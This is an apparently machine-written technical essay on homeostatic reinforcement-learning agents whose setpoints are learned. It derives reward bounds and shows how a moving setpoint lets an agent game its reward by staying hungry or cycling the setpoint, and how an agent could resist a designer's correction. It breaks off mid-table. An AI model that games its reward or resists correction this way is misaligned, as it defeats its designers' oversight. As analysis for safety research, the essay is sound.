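# What Goes Wrong When an Agent's Homeostatic Setpoints Are Learned Rather Than Specified

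## Homeostatic agents and where their setpoints come from

Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps quantities such as temperature, blood sugar and water close to particular levels. A cold person shivers and looks for a coat, and stops doing both once warm. Some researchers in artificial intelligence would like to build agents that work the same way. Such an agent tries to reach and keep a certain level of something, rather than get as much of it as possible. These researchers expect it to be safer than an agent that maximizes, because at some point it has enough.

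Much then depends on where the setpoint lies. In the simplest designs, an engineer writes it into the program. Animals' setpoints are not engineered, and a designer who wants an agent to serve needs that nobody can list in advance will be tempted to have the agent learn its setpoint from data or from its own experience. A learned setpoint can drift, and an agent whose behavior affects it may push it toward a value that is easier to satisfy. How much of the promised safety remains is an open question that takes some mathematics to answer.

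### Reward as the relief of a need

Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and learns by trial and error a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the sum of its future rewards. The sum usually gives later rewards less weight, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't specify what should be rewarded, so the designer decides, and may well give +1 for every food pellet whether the agent is starving or full. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) starts from this gap.

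Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, dominant in psychology in the 1940s and 1950s, held that an outcome rewards an animal because it relieves a need. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin put this idea into mathematical form in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011) and developed it in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014).

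The internal state, written h, is the list of quantities that the agent regulates: h₁ might be energy, h₂ water, and so on. The setpoint, written s, is the level of each that the agent acts to maintain. The drive, D, measures how far apart the two are:

D(h) = (|s₁ − h₁|ⁿ + |s₂ − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The drive is zero at the setpoint and positive everywhere else. The exponents n and m set its shape. With n = m = 2 it is the ordinary straight-line distance (the 2014 article prints m = n = 1 here, a slip that the 2011 paper does not have), and with n = 2 and m = 1 it is the squared distance. The homeostatic reward for a step is the amount by which the step reduces the drive:

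r = D(before) − D(after)

A step that takes the agent away from its setpoint therefore earns a negative reward.

When n is greater than m and m is greater than 1, some familiar facts about appetite follow from the formula. A larger meal is more rewarding, as long as it does not take the animal past the setpoint. The same meal is more rewarding to a hungrier animal and less rewarding to one that is also thirsty. The animal will also prefer a steady supply to a gamble with the same average, because one large shortfall is worse than several small ones.

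A homeostatic agent can also act before a deficit occurs. Keramati and Gutkin model a 1980 experiment in which rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the temperature drop gradually disappeared, and when the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent with a fixed setpoint learned the same warming response to the cue because it made the coming deviation smaller. Anticipation alone therefore does not show that a setpoint has moved.

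### What the rewards add up to

If an agent has a single need with a squared drive, D = (s − h)², and starts at h = 0 with a setpoint of s = 1, its initial drive is 1. Moving to h = 1 reduces the drive to 0 and gives a reward of 1. Continuing to h = 2 raises the drive back to 1 and gives a reward of −1. Continuing to h = 3 raises the drive to 4 and gives a further reward of −3.

Here are four routes from h = 0 to the setpoint, each three steps long, with a discount factor of 0.9. The last column adds up the drive after each step, discounted the same way as the rewards.

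| Route | Rewards | Plain sum | Discounted sum | Discounted deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 → 1 → 2 → 1 | 1, −1, 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.9 |
| 0 → 0 → 0 → 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 1.9 |
| 0 → 3 → 1 → 1 | −3, 4, 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 4 |

The order of the discounted sums is exactly the reverse of the order of the deviations. This is the theorem at the center of the theory. With γ below 1, Keramati and Gutkin proved, the policy that collects the most discounted reward is also the policy that keeps the discounted deviation from the setpoint lowest. The proof is a matter of collecting terms. Write D₀ for the starting drive and D₁, D₂, D₃ for the drive after each step. Then

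r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ = (D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂) − γ²D₃

If the route ends at the setpoint, D₃ is zero. The total is then a constant, D₀, minus a positive multiple of the discounted deviation, so raising the total means lowering the deviation. Longer routes give the same pattern with more terms. The proof assumes that the setpoint stays fixed and that every route being compared ends there. The second assumption is milder, because the last term shrinks to zero anyway when an agent runs indefinitely and its drive stays within limits.

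Discounting matters more here than usual. When γ is 1, the middle term vanishes, and that term is the agent's only reason to prefer one route over another. All four routes in the table then give the same total reward, including the one that passes through h = 3. Keramati and Gutkin compare the undiscounted case to a hill walk between two given places, where the climbs and descents cancel out to leave only the difference in height between start and finish.

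That cancellation has a second consequence, and much of the argument about safety turns on it. Add up the undiscounted rewards of an episode of any length T:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

Each intermediate drive appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel. Since the final drive cannot be negative, the homeostatic reward summed over an episode is at most the starting drive, D₀. We call this limit the telescoping bound. It also holds with discounting, because every term that the discounted formula subtracts from D₀ is zero or more. An agent that starts at its setpoint therefore cannot earn a positive total reward, and if it makes itself hungry in order to enjoy a meal, it ends up no better off than if it had done nothing.

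The derivation holds for any sequence of non-negative numbers, regardless of the shape of the drive, the agent's policy or the environment. It does require that the drive at the end of one step equal the drive at the start of the next. This is automatic when the setpoint is fixed but needs checking when the setpoint moves.

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) trained neural-network agents with an energy setpoint of 0, a drive equal to the squared deviation from that setpoint, and a reward of 100 times the reduction in drive. In one environment, energy fell by 0.003 at every step, a meal restored 0.1, and the episode ended if energy left the range from −1 to 1. An agent there that regulates only its own energy starts with a drive of at most 1, so its total reward for an episode cannot exceed 100, however long the episode lasts.

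The bound limits how much total reward the agent can gain but not how much it can lose, because a squared drive grows without limit as the internal state moves away from its setpoint. The bound also doesn't limit consumption. Yoshida and Man's agent needs a meal about every 33 steps for as long as it runs, so the amount of food it eats grows in proportion to its lifetime, while its total reward does not.

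### Objectives that can be satisfied

A satiable objective is one that an agent can meet in full, after which more of the same adds nothing. An agent that maximizes the number of paperclips in a box doesn't have a satiable objective, because one more paperclip always raises its score. If its score instead stops rising at a hundred paperclips, the objective is satiable. A homeostatic objective also penalizes excess, so the hundred-and-first paperclip would lower the score. Economists call such a peak a bliss point.

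Some human desires are easier to satisfy than others. *Can the AI be satisfied*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, gives oxygen as an example of something people want only until they have enough. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but the same person on land does not stockpile oxygen canisters. The desire for wealth or acclaim is much harder to satisfy.

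There are other ways to build "enough" into an agent. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that receive a bounded region of acceptable outcomes, measured on several scales, and act so that the expected total falls inside it. Every point in the region satisfies the main objective, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them. Quantilizers limit optimization pressure by sampling from the higher-scoring part of a trusted distribution of actions. Homeostatic agents differ from both because they tie "enough" to one or, usually, several quantities that they must keep regulating.

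### The safety case

Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, argues for homeostatic objectives in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025). Pihlakas suggests a reward equal to the negative weighted sum of squared distances from the setpoints. This penalizes the agent for its drive at every step, whereas Keramati and Gutkin's reward is given for reducing the drive. By Keramati and Gutkin's theorem, a discounting agent should learn the same behavior from either reward, as long as it cannot end the episode early. If it can, an agent penalized at every step may learn to end the episode to avoid further penalties.

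The central argument is that a bounded goal limits what is at stake. An agent tasked with making a hundred paperclips makes about a hundred and then, if its other needs are met, rests instead of trying to improve a result that is already good enough. In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, a set of test environments for AI agents, Pihlakas (2024) argues that lower stakes weaken the incentive for extreme actions. They also "arguably" reduce the effect of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

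The most persuasive part of the case for homeostatic agents is the link to Goodhart's law. A reward is nearly always a proxy for something else, as eating is for health. Eating more improves health when food is scarce but harms it when food is plentiful, so an animal with a constant reward for eating would eat itself to death once it had enough food. An appetite that weakens with each mouthful, and turns into aversion past fullness, keeps the animal in the range where eating is still good for it. In principle, a designer could add the same negative feedback to any reward, given some idea of where that reward stops being a good proxy.

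A squared drive also makes an agent balance its needs. Suppose the agent is 3 units short of food and 1 unit short of water, so its drive is 9 + 1, or 10. A unit of food reduces the drive to 5, for a reward of 5, while a unit of water reduces it only to 9, for a reward of 1, so the agent eats first. After two units of food, both deficits are 1, and a unit of either gives the same reward. Once the agent has enough food, no further amount of it makes up for thirst. An agent that maximizes the total of food and water will instead collect whichever is easier to get. Pihlakas's environments test for balance directly, with separate penalties for too little and too much of each.

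Some evidence supports the claim about extremes. Keramati and Gutkin simulated agents that started 30 units from their setpoint with no prior knowledge and moved one unit up or down at a time. One agent never strayed more than 40 units from its setpoint in a million trials, and the largest deviation among 100,000 agents that ran for 1,500 trials each was 61 units. The agents learned to avoid dangerous states without visiting them. But they could only move along a line in single steps, so they never had a drastic action to refuse.

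Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) placed language models in simple, long-running tasks, some of which required only that the model hold one or more quantities steady, and reported failures resembling those of a runaway optimizer. The models were given the bounded objective as a task, which is different from having learned under a bounded reward. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a system will behave moderately because its objective is bounded.

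Pihlakas also concludes that an agent built to expect changing setpoints has little reason to resist correction. That claim needs separate treatment because it concerns how the agent responds to the change. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* makes a related proposal, which is to satisfy an AI's unintended wants when doing so is easy, because an AI that already has those things gains less by taking control.

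### Where the case assumes the right level

The telescoping bound holds for any setpoint, but its size depends on the setpoint. Starting from h = 0, an agent with s = 1 can gain at most 1, and an agent with s = 1,000 can gain at most a million. If the useful level is 1, the bound on the second agent is of little practical use, because the agent keeps acquiring far past that level. If it can't reach 1,000, it acts much like a maximizer for as long as it runs. The claim that satisfied agents rest therefore applies only to agents that can reach their setpoints.

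Balance fares worse, because one bad setpoint can distort how the agent pursues all the others. Suppose an agent has setpoints of 1 for food, 1 for water and 100 for coins, and starts with none of the three. Its reward is 1 for the first unit of food and 100² − 99², or 199, for the first coin. Squaring the distance is meant to direct effort to the most neglected need, and it still does, but coins count as the most neglected need only because their setpoint is 100. The feedback protects against Goodhart's law only if the setpoint lies within the range where the proxy tracks the real goal. Human appetite evolved when calories were scarce, so it only imperfectly prevents overeating when food is plentiful.

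A small error in the setpoint can produce a large error in behavior. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025), a conference abstract, reports that the optimal strategy in a given environment can switch suddenly as the setpoint changes.

Two further problems would remain even if every setpoint were in the right place. First, the drive does not protect any need it leaves out. In the simplest of Yoshida and Man's experiments, one agent controlled the food and could eat it or pass it to a partner that had none. When the agent's drive covered only its own energy, it rarely shared, and letting it observe the partner's energy made little difference. It shared once the experimenters added half of the partner's drive to its own. Second, *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an agent with many satiable wants and one insatiable want is insatiable as a whole.

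### Four origins of a setpoint

The safety case therefore leans on whatever process puts the setpoint where it is. That process can take four forms.

A specified setpoint is one that the designer writes into the program, as Yoshida and Man did when they set the energy setpoint to 0. Nothing the agent experiences can change it, but the level the agent maintains may still differ from it. Keramati and Gutkin modeled very tasty food by adding a bonus, T, to the reward for each meal, regardless of the agent's hunger. They showed that, for a squared drive and meals of size K, the bonus makes the agent value a meal exactly as it would with no bonus and a setpoint of s + T/(2K), where s is the specified setpoint. If s, K and T are all 1, the agent eats as if its setpoint were 1.5. In their simulation, the agent overate and stayed above its specified setpoint.

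Setpoints from the other three origins can be called learned. One of these origins is a search that runs outside the agent's lifetime, such as evolution. Keramati and Gutkin treat the setpoint and the two exponents of the drive as free parameters of an evolutionary process. Engineers can imitate this process. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a study of agents that cheat their own homeostatic rewards, credits Singh and colleagues with the idea of treating an agent's internal rewards as the outcome of an evolutionary search for the reward functions under which agents do best by the designer's measure. An individual agent cannot alter a setpoint found this way, but the setpoint suits the conditions of the search, and nothing updates it when those conditions change.

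Such a search need not produce a setpoint stored as a readable number. Some physiologists doubt that bodies store setpoints at all, and think that weight, for example, settles wherever opposing influences balance. Keramati and Gutkin reply that one can rewrite such a system as a drive with its setpoint at the balance point. This is mathematically convenient, but the setpoint may be visible only in what the agent does, which makes the agent harder to inspect.

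Designers who want an agent to look after people may instead fit the setpoint to human data before deploying the agent. The theory suggests a way to do this, because Keramati and Gutkin link the drive to probability, making the chance of finding an organism in state h proportional to e^(−D(h)). With a squared drive, this is a bell curve centered on the setpoint, and the setpoint that best fits a set of observations is their average. A heating system that learns from homes kept at 17, 18 and 19 degrees will therefore settle on 18. If the tenants chose those temperatures because they could not afford more heating, the average reflects their bills and tells the system little about their comfort. A doctor could catch such a mistake in a setpoint for body temperature. But Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that people's financial goals also work as setpoints, and there is no physiological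 standard to check those against.

Finally, the setpoint may change while the agent is acting, under a rule that depends on the agent's own experience. What the agent does today can then alter how much it needs tomorrow, and the equivalence theorem no longer applies as it stands, because its proof treats s as a constant. Yoshida and colleagues note that the drive can be defined around a moving setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin kept theirs fixed and left the moving case to future work, but they suggested that a rising setpoint might explain tolerance and, through tolerance, drug addiction and obesity.

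## How a setpoint is learned and what its movement does to the reward

A designer who knows the right level for every need, and expects it to stay right, should fix those levels in the program. Often neither condition holds. A designer can't know in advance what temperature a particular household likes, and that preference may change when a baby arrives. An agent that learns its setpoint can handle both problems, but the learning also changes what the agent gets homeostatic reward for and how much of it the agent can get in total.

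### Reasons to learn a setpoint

Setpoints for abstract goals are the hardest to specify. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield start from what they call the reward paradox. A video game gives its player points, but an animal that eats an apple gets no external score, so it has to work out the apple's value for itself. Keramati and Gutkin's drive offers a way to do that for food and water, and Juechems and Summerfield extend it to the rest of human life. On their account, people form new setpoints as they learn, for things like financial stability and moral worth, and value an action by how much closer it brings them to those setpoints. For example, a student who has decided to become a lawyer studies for her exams because doing so brings her closer to law school, without having to compare every possible future.

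Juechems and Summerfield's best example of a setpoint that biology does not supply concerns money. In a 1997 study by Camerer and colleagues, taxi drivers tended to go home once they had earned a fixed amount, even when customers were plentiful. A driver who wanted the most money for the hours worked would stay out longer at such times. The finding suggests that the drivers had a target, but it doesn't show where the target came from, and Juechems and Summerfield concede that "we do not know how goals are computed". They guess that complex goals grow out of simpler needs, that friends and advertising supply some of them, and that the choice is partly arbitrary. Engineers therefore can't copy the process, and they might not want to if advertisers can influence it.

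The right level for a setpoint may also change while the agent is running. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, simulated groups of six artificial animals that shared a food supply. In one world the supply stayed at four items. In two others it fell to one and recovered, gradually or abruptly. Some agents kept an energy setpoint of 0.7 throughout, while others lowered theirs under stress and so sought less food when it was scarce. Across the three worlds, the agents with the movable setpoint lived about 13% longer on average (interval 0.3% to 26%). The advantage was larger where the food supply varied more.

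That modestly supports letting setpoints move, but every fixed-setpoint agent had the same energy setpoint, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a moving setpoint from that of a sometimes lower one. A setpoint fixed at 0.6 might have done as well. Khan's other measure of success, the average distance between internal state and setpoint, is harder to interpret, because moving the setpoint toward a hungry agent's internal state shortens the distance without feeding the agent.

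A changing world doesn't always require a changing setpoint. Yoshida (2025), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning in Homeostatic Regulation*, gave a simulated agent three places to look for food, only one of which held any. The food moved at random about once every hundred steps, while the energy setpoint stayed at 0. An agent that had a memory and received its own last action as an input learned to search again when the food moved, and it survived longer than an agent without that input. A specified setpoint was enough because the agent's need for energy stayed the same when the food moved.

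### Rules for moving a setpoint

The simplest update rule is a running average:

sₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)sₜ + αxₜ

Here xₜ is the latest observation, and α, between 0 and 1, is its weight. With α = 0.1, the influence of an observation halves about every seven steps. Juechems and Summerfield suggest a running average over the options a person has recently encountered. In a homeostatic agent, x could also be the agent's internal state, in which case the agent learns to defend whatever level that state has recently had.

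Khan's agents respond to a stress signal instead. The signal, C, imitates the hormone cortisol and stays between 0 and 1. Its inputs are E, the agent's average distance from its setpoints, and R, the average availability of the food and company it can see:

change in C per step = 0.005 × (E − R)

change in s per step = −2 × (change in C) + 0.001 × (0.7 − s)

Suppose an agent with an energy setpoint of 0.7 has an average shortfall of 0.3 and sees neither food nor company. In one step, its stress rises by 0.0015 and its energy setpoint falls by 0.003. Once stress stops changing, the last term pulls the setpoint back toward 0.7, closing half the gap in about 700 steps. Hard limits keep the setpoint between 0.5 and 1. The rule contains a loop in which a shortfall raises stress, stress lowers the setpoint, and a lower setpoint makes the shortfall smaller.

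People can also supply the information. A heating system might offer a resident two temperatures, a and b, and ask which is better. A common way to model such answers makes the preferred option the one with the smaller drive, while allowing for mistakes:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(D(a; s) − D(b; s)))

D(a; s) is the drive at temperature a when the setpoint is s. The system chooses the s that makes the recorded answers most probable. With a squared drive, the difference in the exponent equals (a − b)(a + b − 2s), which is zero when s is halfway between a and b. Each answer therefore indicates which side of the midpoint the setpoint is probably on. If a resident prefers 19 degrees to 23, their setpoint is probably below 21. If they also prefer 19 to 17, it is probably between 18 and 21.

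Developers already train language models with rewards fitted to human comparisons. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes such a reward as an imperfect proxy for what people want. When developers retrain it on new comparisons, the objective changes during learning. A setpoint estimated this way is also an imperfect proxy, and retraining it also changes the objective during learning.

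The remaining method, often called optimal-reward search, is the search outside the agent's lifetime that goes back to Singh and colleagues. Write π_s for the policy that an agent learns when its setpoint is s, and J for the designer's own measure of success, such as how long the agent survives. The search looks for

s* = the s that gives the highest J(π_s)

An inner loop trains the agent on homeostatic reward, and an outer loop adjusts the setpoint s according to J. The outer loop can try many setpoints and keep the best or, if J changes smoothly with s, move s a little in the direction that raises J. Bahrpeyma lists a 2018 method by Zheng and colleagues among those that use measured task performance to tune a reward.

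A setpoint found by outer-loop search may differ from the agent's healthy level. Keramati and Gutkin's agent, with a bonus of 1 for each tasty meal of size 1, ate as if its setpoint were half a unit higher than it was. If the healthy level is 1, a search over setpoints will settle on 0.5, because an agent with that setpoint and that bonus holds its energy at 1. The lower setpoint compensates for a flaw in the design, the bonus. If the tasty food is removed, the same agent will hold its energy at 0.5, half a unit below the healthy level.

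### Two ways to score a step

Once the setpoint can move, the drive can change because the internal state changes or because the setpoint does. Suppose that in one step the internal state goes from hₜ to hₜ₊₁, and the update rule then moves the setpoint from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. The drive before the step is D(hₜ; sₜ). The designer has to choose whether to use sₜ or sₜ₊₁ to calculate the drive after the step.

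Current-setpoint scoring uses the new one, so the reward includes the effect of the setpoint's move:

r = D(hₜ; sₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁; sₜ₊₁)

Old-setpoint scoring uses the one that was in force when the agent acted:

r = D(hₜ; sₜ) − D(hₜ₊₁; sₜ)

The two formulas are identical when the setpoint is fixed, so the question doesn't arise in Keramati and Gutkin's work. If the setpoint moves and D = (s − h)², the formulas can give completely different results.

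| What happens | Current-setpoint reward | Old-setpoint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stays at 0 while the setpoint falls from 1 to 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent stays at 1 while the setpoint rises from 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Agent moves from 0 to a setpoint of 1, which then rises to 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten such rounds, ending with the agent at 10 and the setpoint at 11 | 0 | 10 |

### When the reward counts the setpoint's move

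Under current-setpoint scoring, the drive at the end of one step is also the drive at the start of the next. The intermediate terms cancel as before, and the total for an episode is

D(h₀; s₀) − D(h_T; s_T)

The total reward cannot exceed the starting drive, so the telescoping bound holds however far or often the setpoint moves. But a moving setpoint gives the agent another way to earn the reward. An agent at h = 0 with a setpoint of 1 can earn 1 by eating, or by doing nothing while its setpoint falls to 0. If its setpoint is a running average of its own internal state, it gradually earns that 1 by staying hungry. With α = 0.5, the setpoint falls to 0.5 and then 0.25, and the rewards are 0.75, 0.1875 and so on. If eating takes any effort, doing nothing is the better option.

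Discounting doesn't remove the problem. Writing Dₜ for D(hₜ; sₜ), the discounted total for an agent that runs indefinitely with a bounded drive is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

This is the formula behind Keramati and Gutkin's theorem, and it still links more reward to less deviation. But the deviation is now measured from the current setpoint, so a falling setpoint can reduce it, just as a meal can.

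Whether this misdirects the agent depends on what moves the setpoint. Suppose the setpoint will fall to 0 whatever the agent does, and 0 will then be the right level. An agent already at 0 receives a reward of 1 without acting, and it is right not to eat, because eating would leave it one unit above its need. The reward does no harm because the agent's choices don't affect it. The agent does have to know its setpoint, since it may need to eat at a given energy level today but not at the same level tomorrow. The reward becomes a problem when the agent's own behavior moves the setpoint, because lowering the setpoint then competes directly with getting food as a way to earn reward.

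A theorem about reward shaping seems more reassuring. Reward shaping is the practice of giving a learner extra reward to guide it toward a goal defined by another reward. The standard safe method assigns each state a potential, a score for how promising it is, and gives the learner the discounted change in potential as extra reward. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) proved in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the potential can change over time, as long as each state is scored with the potential it had when the agent visited it. The extra rewards then add the same constant to every route from a given start, so they cannot change which policy is best.

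Their test deliberately made the extra rewards unhelpful. The shortest route through a maze took 41 steps, and at every step they assigned a new random potential between 0 and 50 to the place the agent had entered, so the extra rewards never stabilized. The agent learned more slowly than one without them but still found the 41-step route. The method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training.

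The negative of the drive is a potential, so scoring by the current setpoint has almost exactly the form that Devlin and Kudenko proved safe. But their theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the goal set by another reward, which in the maze was −1 per step and +100 at the exit. The simplest homeostatic agent has no other reward, so the theorem doesn't show that its setpoint can move freely. Bahrpeyma likewise restricts the guarantee to rewards that supplement a task reward, excluding those that replace it.

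Devlin and Kudenko's formula, applied to a drive, would give a reward of D(before) − γD(after). An agent that ran indefinitely on that reward alone would receive a total discounted reward of D₀ whatever it did, so it would have no reason to eat. The homeostatic reward leaves out the γ, which gives the agent a motive to reduce its deviation and therefore to favor movement of the setpoint toward its current state.

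### When the reward ignores the setpoint's move

Old-setpoint scoring looks like the natural repair. It judges the agent by the setpoint it had when it acted and gives it nothing when the setpoint moves to meet it. To find the total, let Mₜ be the drive that the setpoint's move creates:

Mₜ = D(hₜ₊₁; sₜ₊₁) − D(hₜ₊₁; sₜ)

Each old-setpoint reward equals the current-setpoint reward for the same step plus Mₜ. Adding up an episode therefore gives

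total = D₀ − D_T + (M₀ + M₁ + … + M_T₋₁)

The last bracket has no upper limit. The ten rounds in the table start and end with a drive of 1, and each rise in the setpoint adds 1 to the drive, so the total reward is 1 − 1 + 10 = 10. A thousand rounds would give a total of 1,000. Discounting caps the total, but at a level unrelated to the starting drive. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. An agent would collect the same total from a constant reward of 1 per food pellet, the kind of reward that homeostatic agents were meant to replace.

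A setpoint could realistically rise after each success. In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017), every simulated infusion of cocaine raises the setpoint a little, up to a maximum.

A maximum limits the size of each reward but not how many the agent can collect. If the setpoint alternates between 0 and 1, the agent can move to 1 for a reward of 1, then move back for another 1 after the setpoint drops to 0. The total grows for as long as the cycle continues, even though the agent and the setpoint both stay between 0 and 1. Khan's limits of 0.5 and 1 would reduce the reward for each move between the limits to 0.25. Khan's agents don't learn from reward, so this incentive never arose in those simulations. It would arise for a reinforcement learner with the same limits if its reward were scored against the old setpoint.

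This kind of failure has occurred in reinforcement learning before. Bahrpeyma describes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle received extra reward for progress toward its goal. It learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly, because there was no penalty for riding away. Old-setpoint scoring has the same flaw, since it penalizes the agent when its energy falls but not when its setpoint rises, though either leaves it equally hungry.

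Even an agent with no influence over its setpoint will go wrong. Suppose the setpoint rises by 0.1 after every step, and the agent can raise its internal state by 0.1 per step. One agent starts each step 0.1 behind, closes the gap, and earns 0.1², or 0.01. Another starts each step a full unit behind, raises its state by the same 0.1, and earns 1² − 0.9², or 0.19. The second agent earns nineteen times as much on every step. The first agent could get into that position by leaving its internal state unchanged for nine steps, giving up only the small rewards it would have earned in that time.

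Such an agent gains reward by staying in need. Under a fixed setpoint, the negative reward for getting hungry cancels the extra value of the later meal. Old-setpoint scoring removes that negative reward whenever the hunger comes from a change in the setpoint. This breaks the link between more reward and less deviation, which current-setpoint scoring preserves in altered form. Current-setpoint scoring is therefore the better choice if a setpoint must move while the agent learns, provided that the agent can't do much to move it.

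Pihlakas recommends a different formula, which penalizes the agent for its drive at every step. The total is never positive, so the agent can't accumulate positive reward from a rising setpoint, but it still does better when the setpoint moves toward its current state. A designer could also use current-setpoint scoring but give no reward when a setpoint move reduces the drive. This keeps the telescoping bound and stops rewarding the agent for doing nothing. However, if the setpoint wavers up and down, the agent loses reward on every move away from its state and regains none on the way back. If the agent could hold its setpoint still, it would have reason to do so, even when the designer was trying to correct it.

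The bound can also disappear by accident. Many learning algorithms store past steps and train on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma warns against keeping the recorded value for the start of a stored step while recomputing the value for its end with a later potential, because the terms no longer cancel. For example, a homeostatic agent might store a step on which it stood still at 0 with a setpoint of 1 and received a reward of 0. If the setpoint has since fallen to 0 and the program recomputes only the final drive, the reward for that step becomes 1, and the algorithm may train on it hundreds of times. Recomputing both drives with the same setpoint avoids this.

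### Freezing a learned setpoint

All of these effects come from the setpoint's movement, so a designer can stop them by fixing the setpoint when training ends. The two scoring formulas then agree again, and the setpoint creates no new drive. The telescoping bound holds, with the starting drive measured from the fixed setpoint. During use, the agent cannot move the setpoint closer to its current state or earn reward from a rising need.

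Any error in the learned setpoint remains after it is frozen. If a household is comfortable at 21 degrees and the system has learned 18, the agent will hold the house at 18 with a drive of zero. Measured from the right setpoint, the drive is 9 at every step, but the agent's reward doesn't reflect this. Collecting more data before freezing the setpoint reduces only the error from random scatter. If single readings typically scatter by 2 degrees around their average, the mean of a hundred independent readings will typically be within about 0.2 degrees of it. But if the readings are biased, like those from the tenants who could not afford more heating, collecting more of them only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong level.

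Freezing the setpoint doesn't retrain the agent, either. A policy that learned to stay hungry while the setpoint was rising may keep that habit after the setpoint stops, because its behavior depends on past rewards. Settling the setpoint before training the policy against it is safer, because the bound then applies while the agent forms its habits.

A frozen setpoint also can't follow a need that changes, which was one of the two reasons for learning it. The designer might compromise by revising it once a month. Within each month the setpoint is fixed and the bound holds, but the designer must still choose between the scoring rules for each revision. If the reward leaves out the change in drive caused by the revision, every month begins with a new drive to relieve, and the agent can earn at most the sum of twelve starting drives in a year. If the reward includes that change, the agent gains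 whenever the new setpoint is closer to its internal state. Either way, an agent that gives weight to next month's reward has an incentive to influence the revision. Training it on episodes that end before each revision, with no credit for anything later, would remove that incentive, but it would also remove the agent's reason to prepare for next month's needs.

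## Why a setpoint that follows experience drifts

Unlike a frozen setpoint, one that keeps following the agent's experience can drift far from any useful level, even when the agent gains nothing by moving it. This happens because the agent's experience determines the setpoint, and the agent shapes that experience by regulating toward the setpoint.

### A two-variable model

The simplest case is an agent whose setpoint is a running average of its own internal state. The model below is invented for illustration.

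hₜ₊₁ = hₜ − k(hₜ − sₜ) + d + noise

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + α(hₜ − sₜ)

At each step, the agent moves its internal state a fraction k of the way to its setpoint, while a constant push d and random noise disturb that state. The setpoint then moves a fraction α of the way to the internal state. Here k is 0.5, α is 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the state and setpoint both start at 0. The model has no reward, so the agent has no incentive to prefer one setpoint to another.

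Both lines depend on h and s only through the gap between them. If we add 50 to both, the agent behaves exactly as before, 50 units higher up. Subtracting the second line from the first shows what happens to the gap:

next gap = (1 − k − α) × gap + d + noise

The multiplier is 0.49, so about half of any gap disappears in one step. The common level of the two variables behaves differently. Define it as the weighted average m = (αh + ks)/(α + k), which with these numbers is 98% setpoint. Then

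next m = 1 × m + (α/(α + k)) × (d + noise)

The multipliers 0.49 and 1 are the eigenvalues of the update, the factors by which it scales particular combinations of the variables. A disturbance to a combination fades if its eigenvalue is below 1. The common level has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so any disturbance to it is permanent, because nothing pulls the level back to where it started.

Without a push, the common level takes random steps with a standard deviation of 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. These steps partly cancel, so the level's typical distance from its start grows with the square root of time, reaching about 2 after 10,000 steps and about 20 after a million.

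A constant push moves a learned setpoint much further than noise does, because its effects all point the same way. With d = 0.2, an agent with a specified setpoint settles 0.4 above it, where its correction of 0.5 × 0.4 offsets the push. The learned setpoint moves by about 0.0039 per step, or about 39 over 10,000 steps. Even a push of 0.01, a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation, would move it about 2 in that time, as far as the noise typically does. The same push would shift the agent with a specified setpoint by 0.02.

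Tasty food could push a learned setpoint upward. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, food with a bonus of 1 kept the agent half a unit above its setpoint. If that setpoint followed the agent's energy with α = 0.01, it would rise by 0.005 per step. The agent would keep eating to stay half a unit above it, so its energy would climb steadily instead of staying at a fixed level. Models of addiction also use rising setpoints, but in those models the drug itself raises the setpoint.

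A running average does not always behave this way. If a heating system averages the temperatures that residents choose on a manual dial, and those choices don't depend on what the system does, its setpoint settles near their average choice. The multiplier is then 1 − α, or 0.99, so old disturbances fade. The setpoint drifts when the system instead averages the temperature of a house that it is heating to that setpoint, because most of what it observes then results from its own previous setting.

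### Why the drive gives no warning

People usually check on a homeostatic agent by looking at its drive, which here is the squared gap. The table compares the two agents under the push of 0.2. The first three rows are long-run averages, and the last is the average position after 10,000 steps.

| | Specified setpoint | Learned setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between internal state and setpoint | 0.40 | 0.39 |
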